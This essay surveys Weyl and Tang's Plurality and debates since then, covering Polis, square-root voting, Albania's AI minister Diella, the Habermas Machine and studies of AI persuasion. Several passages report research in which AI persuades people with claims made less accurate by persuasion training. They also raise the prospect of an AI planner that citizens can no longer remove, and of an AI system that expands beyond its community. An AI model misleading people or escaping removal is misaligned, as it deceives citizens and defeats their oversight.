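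Weyl and Tang draw part of their case from the study of complex systems. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny change now can make a huge difference later, so nobody can predict the details far ahead. Other problems have exact solutions in theory but would take impossibly long to compute. Many complex systems develop their most interesting behaviour between rigid order and randomness. They compare this middle region to a free society, with Technocracy towards too much order and Libertarianism towards chaos.

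Parliaments, citizens' assemblies and all other decision-makers face these limits too, since none of them can predict a chaotic economy. Weather forecasters cope by running many simulations and starting again when new measurements arrive, and an AI planner could do the same. A passage Buterin contributed to the book shows how simplification can succeed. Three bodies moving under gravity are unpredictable, but engineers handle trillions of gas molecules well enough using temperature and pressure. Complexity is a reason to distrust detailed long-term plans and to keep revising them, whoever makes them.

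The German sociologist Georg Simmel provides a more promising argument. As Plurality's *Connected Society* explains, Simmel thought that people become individuals by belonging to many groups at once. A person in a small village works, worships and celebrates with the same people, while a person in a city may work with one group, worship with another and support a football team with a third. The more groups she belongs to, the less likely anyone else is to have the same combination. A planner who knows her only as a citizen, or only as a nurse, will miss what she knows from the rest of her life. New groups also keep forming, so any list of them soon goes out of date.

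This is a strong argument against a planner that treats people as interchangeable. But an AI system could, in principle, keep track of far more affiliations than a ministry can. Weyl and Tang cite research in which models that simulated the diversity of the best scientific teams made discoveries beyond those of ordinary science. They also admit that uniform treatment has advantages. Governments could hardly have paid pensions to millions of people without one simple list of who was entitled to what. A basic income is also deliberately uniform, and many of its supporters like it because no official has to judge how anyone lives.

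Only the argument against having a single planner survives. Weyl and Tang cite studies of science in which separate teams using different methods produced more reliable results than closely connected teams using similar ones. Separate teams make different mistakes and can catch each other's, but a single planner has no other team to check its work. The argument barely applies to a country where cities, ministries and companies use different AI systems and compare results, though it would apply if all those systems were copies of one model.

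In Plurality's *Collaborative Technology and Democracy*, Weyl and Tang make a broader argument against writing down a single measure of social welfare and maximising it. They expect people to discover faults in their own idea of the good as they get to know others unlike them, so a measure fixed in advance will become wrong. This argument applies to any number of planners with fixed goals, human or machine, but not to an AI planner that changes its goals when citizens tell it to. The remaining objection to that planner is the one Weyl raised in 2019, that citizens might no longer be able to remove it.

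### Taiwan's debate over Uber

Weyl and Tang's favourite example of the alternative is Taiwan's consultation on the ride-hailing company Uber. It began in 2015 and took place on vTaiwan, a public consultation platform that used a program called Polis.

On Polis, participants write short statements about an issue and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. They cannot reply to one another, which leaves little room for quarrels. The program compares everyone's votes, draws a map that places people who vote alike close together, and divides the participants into groups. It then highlights the statements that win support in every group. In *Polis*, the program's developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), call this mapping a "high dimensional" opinion space because each new statement adds another way people can differ.

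The method suits Simmel's picture of society, since people who disagree about whether Uber should operate may still agree that passengers need insurance. It also partly addresses Weyl's earlier complaint that outsiders can speak to experts only through votes and "likes", because participants write the statements as well as vote on them.

Nishio's *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?* summarises an account that Tang published in 2016. Four opinion groups merged into two within days, and people in one of them wanted the authorities to cancel the registration of Uber's Taiwanese company. Tang's title called the outcome vTaiwan's "coherent blended volition", a phrase the AI researcher Ben Goertzel coined for his variation on Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what humanity would want. Weyl and Tang report that thousands of people took part and reached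 a rough consensus, which protected drivers while keeping the benefits of the new service, and that the government implemented it.

The consensus did not end the conflict. Uber suspended its service in Taiwan in February 2017 after the government imposed heavy fines, and returned two months later in partnership with licensed car rental companies. The process also involved some technical authority. *Sorting a Public*, an independent study of the same debate, examines how moderators and the algorithm shaped the issue along with the users. Nobody ran a second consultation without Polis for comparison. But the case shows that a government can use a statistical program to find points of agreement and still make the decision itself.

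### The square-root rule

Buterin guesses that a governance system's success depends about 20% on its formal rules and about 80% on the conversation beforehand. Polis is a tool for that conversation. For the vote itself, Plurality's *⿻ Voting* proposes giving less weight to people who vote as a bloc.

The British statistician Lionel Penrose first published the idea in 1946. If 10,000 people vote independently and each is equally likely to vote yes or no, most of their votes cancel out, and the typical margin is around 100, the square root of 10,000. A bloc of 100 people who always vote together can therefore move the result about as much as 10,000 independent voters typically do. To correct for this, the rule gives N coordinated voters only √N votes and adds up the votes of independent groups.

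| How 10,000 people are connected | Calculation | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc of 10,000 | √10,000 | 100 |
| Ten independent blocs of 1,000 | 10 × √1,000 | about 316 |
| 10,000 independent people | 10,000 × √1 | 10,000 |

A proposal with supporters in ten unconnected communities beats one with the same number of supporters in a single community. Weyl and Tang hope this would stop the same majority from winning every time and encourage new alliances across old divisions. The European Union already uses a similar rule for some votes among member states.

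The rule sacrifices equality between citizens. Members of a trade union or a persecuted religious minority may vote alike because they have the same problem, and the rule would give each of them less say for that reason. Plurality also notes that the simple formula is ideal only if each bloc is perfectly united and has no connection to the others. Real groups overlap, so officials would need a record of who is connected to whom, which citizens might reasonably not want the state to keep. Citizens would also find it hard to check how the system had weighted their own vote, which is a failure of legibility in Weyl's sense.

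### Voters who fake independence

Buterin raised the practical objection that the rule would reward organised groups for pretending to be independent, which they have long done to look more legitimate. In the table, the bloc of 10,000 would triple its votes by posing as ten separate groups and multiply them by a hundred if its members all posed as strangers. If the system judged independence from social media posts, people would write posts that made them look unconnected, or have bots write them.

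His remedy is to measure connection from the votes themselves. People vote on several issues at once, and each pair of voters shares one vote, which the system divides among the issues they agree on. In his example, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes on issue C, while David and Eve vote no. David and Eve agree on nothing else, so their whole vote counts as a no on C. The other three agree on almost everything, so each of their pairs splits its vote among several issues. If Alice and Bob agree on four issues, and each agrees with Charlie on three, their pairs give C a quarter, a third and a third of a vote, or 11/12 in total. No therefore wins by 1 to 11/12, although three of the five voters chose yes.

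Someone who controls many accounts can still gain disproportionate influence. A hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs. If they vote identically on ten issues, each pair gives a tenth of a vote to each issue, for a total of 495 votes per issue. Two hundred accounts form 19,900 pairs and give each issue 1,990 votes, so doubling the accounts roughly quadruples the influence. Buterin acknowledges this weakness in the related case of funding, where the amount an attacker can take grows with the square of the number of accounts, and he describes the ideal design as an open research problem.

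He expects an attacker's accounts to agree on everything, because that serves the attacker's interests best. But an attacker who cares about only one of the ten issues could make the accounts look just like real people with nothing in common by letting them vote at random on the other nine. Each pair would then agree on about half of those nine by chance, and would give the important issue about a fifth of a vote on average instead of a tenth.

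A related method is already used to distribute money. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, used to top up donations with quadratic funding, a formula that favours projects with many small donors over projects with a few large ones. Two donors who cooperate can exploit that formula to take up to the whole fund. In 2023 Gitcoin switched to a version that accounts for connections between donors. This version had directed $2.9 million by the time of *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*. Gitcoin members described in interviews for the study how the method had worked for them, but interviews are a poor way to find out how many donors had hidden their connections.

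## Replies and evidence since the book, 2024 to 2026

The most searching reply to the book was an August 2024 review by Buterin, one of its contributors. He was largely sympathetic, but he doubted whether the book's ideas suit a world of very fast growth, and he noted that it doesn't explain what makes one idea better than another.

### When small leads become large ones

Weyl and Tang hope that their methods can raise economic output by 10%, add a percentage point to its growth rate and extend human life by two decades. Buterin called these ambitious goals for the next ten years, but he wants technology to change life far more than that. He saw that this might conflict with pluralism. A society with many centres of power is stable as long as small differences between them stay small. If growth keeps accelerating, even the relative differences widen, and eventually one party overtakes everyone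 else.

If party A starts at size 1.1 and party B at 1.0, and both grow by the same percentage each year, A stays 10% ahead. If each party's growth rate instead equals its size squared, a party twice as large grows four times as fast, and a party that starts at size s reaches s ÷ (1 − s × t) at time t.

| Time | A | B | A as a multiple of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
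| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

A and B look close for most of the period, and then A pulls far ahead. Just after time 0.9 the formula makes A infinitely large, which is impossible, so it can only describe growth before energy, materials or something else runs short. It also assumes that B learns nothing from A, whereas real competitors copy each other.

Buterin conceded that growth and pluralism had conflicted before. The Industrial Revolution displaced guilds and extended family ties, and economists often attribute the growth that followed to the large-scale industry that replaced them. But he thought the book offered tools that the guilds lacked. Anyone who built something very powerful would own only part of it, and quadratic funding would pay for public goods. Civilisation as a whole could then grow explosively without any one member becoming dominant.

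Making A and B equal gets harder the longer a government waits. It would have to transfer about 9% of what A has at time 0.5, 23% at time 0.8, and 45% at time 0.9. By time 0.9, A is eleven times as strong as B and much better able to refuse. Shared ownership therefore has to be in place before A's lead opens up, when sharing still looks unnecessary.

In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published figures suggesting that there may be little time. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, whereas in March 2025 it had put the doubling time at about seven months. At the newer pace, a developer seven months ahead of a rival has models with almost four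 times the rival's time horizon, compared with twice at the older pace.

A time horizon measures skill, and skill does not turn into wealth or power at a fixed rate. Still, if the trend continued, the time horizon of AI systems would grow about a hundredfold while a parliament spent two years on an ownership law. The law would also apply only within the country, so it could not restrain a foreign company or government that was in the lead. And a share in a company's income would not limit the company's power unless the share carried votes. Buterin's remedy could work, but only for a country, or more likely a group of countries, that adopted it early.

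### Better and worse ideas

Buterin's other complaint was that the book discusses getting more out of diverse perspectives but hardly ever discusses some perspectives being right. Other writers who worry about the quality of public opinion want to limit democracy. The economist Garett Jones, for instance, argues for longer terms of office and more appointed officials. Buterin preferred to look for a system in which anyone can take part and the best ideas still win.

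He suggested prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a particular event happens. If a contract that would pay $1 costs 3 cents, the implied chance of the event is about 3%. Contracts on a civil war in Britain, which Elon Musk had called "inevitable", traded at that price on the betting site Polymarket. Traders gain or lose money and influence depending on how often they are right.

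Anyone can bet in an ordinary prediction market, but one person betting $1 million moves the price as much as a million people betting $1 each. Buterin would give each person a subsidy to bet with and forbid them to let anyone else place the bets. A nurse who knows that her hospital is about to run short of staff would then have a reason to bet on it. He also proposed running a Polis-style discussion alongside the market, perhaps giving more weight to people who have predicted well in the past.

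This remedy gets harder to apply as AI improves. METR reported that public models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. If AI also became the best forecaster, its owners would win most of the money. People with a subsidy would ask a model what to bet, and nobody could enforce the ban on outsourcing. Prices might become more accurate, but they would no longer combine what different people know.

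The book's own voting theory offers a partial answer. Citizens who all take their opinions from the same model are a bloc, so the square-root rule would reduce their weight. But the rule is based only on who agrees with whom, so it would also reduce the weight of citizens who agree because the evidence is good.

Prediction markets also need questions that will have a definite answer by a set date. They could estimate how many jobs a new port would create, but not whether those jobs are worth ruining a beach. The economist Robin Hanson once proposed that voters choose a measure of national welfare and that prediction markets be used to select the policies that will raise it. Weyl and Tang would object to fixing the measure in advance. But they could accept the basic division, which is a good defence against the strong reading of Technocracy, in which AI and a small elite decide. If an AI forecasts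 better than any ministry, its predictions about a policy's effects should be considered, but they give it no special authority over what people ought to want.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has given an AI system a ministerial title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a chatbot on the government's online services portal, would join his cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". In a video shown to parliament that month, Diella's avatar said it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). Opposition members banged on their desks, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

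Diella is not legally a minister. According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list it, and Article 2 of the decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, who can deliberate, vote and take responsibility. DW found no evidence that Diella made real decisions, and the government had released no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it.

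Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, examined parliament's 2024 changes to Albania's procurement law. The law allows officials to use AI to help draft requests for bids, support electronic auctions, pause and restart tenders after a complaint, and monitor contracts. But it does not specify which institution is liable when the system goes wrong. Brojka described the announcements about Diella as close to public relations, and understood that the government would buy a different system for tenders.

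Her best argument is that if officials rigged past tenders and nobody caught them, a model trained on the records will learn to favour the same companies. It would then repeat the corruption while making it look impartial. Weyl's worry about the blind spots of formal systems applies here, since the people who know which tenders were crooked are mostly outside the ministry.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), drawing on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, described accusations that senior officials at the agency that built Diella had rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Diella's development was not among those tenders. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted any of them by August 2026. Later that month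 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors call a central figure in the scheme, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show why it matters who controls an AI system, at least as much as whether the system can take a bribe.

At the United Nations in September 2026, Rama was still defending Diella as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported. The start date for AI in procurement is unclear. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), the economy minister promises it "within autumn", but the government's own announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the target as autumn of the following year. Meanwhile,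 the avatar has worked as a presenter, introducing a reform that centralises public purchasing in one video message, covered in 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

Albania is a poor test of rule by AI, because the AI has not governed anything. It is a better test of Weyl's argument about power, because the prime minister gained direct charge of a new office that has no human holder for parliament to question or dismiss. If an AI system begins to score bids, a losing company will need to know whom to sue, which the 2024 changes do not specify.

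### Software that helps people agree

Digital democracy gives AI a more limited role than synthetic technocracy does, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested one version of that role in a large experiment. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe their system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals.

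The system worked with small groups of people in Britain on questions such as whether to lower the voting age:

1. Each participant wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. Another model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined these predictions to pick a winner.
4. Participants criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to write a revised one.

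The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. The revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms. The main results held up in an online citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

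A preference of 56% is a modest win, and the human mediators were other participants, who may be less skilled than professionals. The machine's main advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once. It does not check facts, so a group can agree on something false. Step 3 is also hard to reconcile with Weyl's idea of legibility, since no participant can inspect the model's prediction of how they would vote. But participants can see the result and reject it, which is more than most outsiders can do with a spectrum auction. The developer is one of the three laboratories that Siddarth and colleagues criticised in 2021 for trying to replace people, so a company that pursues autonomous AI can evidently build cooperative tools as well.

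Governments have used related tools on current policy questions, with people still making the decisions. In March 2024 Taiwan sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit a citizens' assembly on fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked images of celebrities. The 447 participants met online in groups of about ten, and software helped moderate and summarise the discussion. More than 85% supported the resulting proposals, and in July the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers' identities. The public was already angry about the advertisements, so the assembly may have sped up a law that was coming anyway.

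In early 2025, residents of the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to propose and vote on ideas for what their community should look like in 25 years. Almost 8,000 people submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, and a Google AI tool sorted and summarised them. Turnout was far higher than at a typical public meeting, but the participants were self-selected, and people agree more easily on goals for the distant future than on immediate decisions such as next year's taxes.

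### AI that persuades

AI that can write a statement everyone accepts can also change people's minds. In June 2026 Hackenburg and coauthors, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

In an earlier study of almost 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and a partly different team examined what makes a chatbot persuasive on political issues. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A citizen talking to such a system would feel well informed while getting less accurate information.

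This is a problem for critics of Technocracy as much as for its supporters. Buterin attributed most of the success of any governance system to the conversation before the vote, and that conversation is now the easiest part to influence. Someone with a persuasive AI can talk privately to thousands of real, unconnected people, with a different argument for each. This defeats the square-root rule without fake accounts, because each of those people will then vote as an independent citizen.

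The finding also makes the Habermas Machine's results harder to interpret. Participants converged after reading a fluent statement by an AI, but not after reading each other's raw opinions. The statement may have helped them see what they had in common, or it may just have been persuasive. A test could give some groups an equally fluent statement that misrepresented their views. If those groups converged on it too, convergence would be much weaker evidence of common ground.

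Persuasion can also do good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a chatbot used evidence to argue against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The important questions are who chooses the system's aim and whether the people talking to it know what that aim is. A public consultation could publish its instructions to the AI, let outside groups test it and use several mediators from different developers. These measures would not protect participants from persuasion on their own phones before the consultation.

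### Where Tang, Weyl and Altman now stand

Tang's position on AI in government has become more specific since the book. In the 2025 essay *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down*, Tang argued that a few companies should not decide what AI systems value, and used Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertisements to show how citizens could decide instead. With Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tang has also proposed replacing the ideal of one universal superintelligence with many small AI systems, each looking after one community. They compare such a system to a *kami*, the spirit of a particular place in Japanese tradition. It would follow its community's rules and would not try to expand or outlast its usefulness.

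On this view, AI can do plenty of work in government, such as translating, summarising and moderating, but it should not govern. However, the proposal depends on everyone showing restraint. If one country or company builds a system that tries to expand, the local systems are in the position of B in the table above. Tang's description of a good outcome is more convincing than the explanation of how to maintain it.

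Weyl has argued mostly about concentrated power. Microsoft's list of his appearances includes a debate with Curtis Yarvin on whether a "CEO dictator" should run the United States. Yarvin is a writer who wants to replace American democracy with rule by a chief executive. He proposes a human ruler, not an AI, but Weyl's 2019 objection to a "genius dictator" applies to both.

The closest thing to a reply from the people he calls technocrats is Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which does not mention the book. Altman still expected AI to bring enormous wealth quickly, but he now wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He added that society should set the broad limits on its use and start discussing them soon. Two months later OpenAI published a survey of about a thousand people around the world on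 how its models should behave, and changed some of its rules in response.

On paper, this brings Altman much closer to Weyl and Tang than their classification of him suggests. In practice, OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, so the public had only an advisory role. Altman also did not explain what would stop superintelligence from becoming concentrated if market forces favored it.

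Yudkowsky, whom Weyl put in the same camp in 2022, went in the opposite direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for an international ban on building superintelligence because they think nobody knows how to control it. Weyl and Tang maintain that societies can choose which technologies to develop, and Yudkowsky and Soares are asking societies to choose not to develop AGI.
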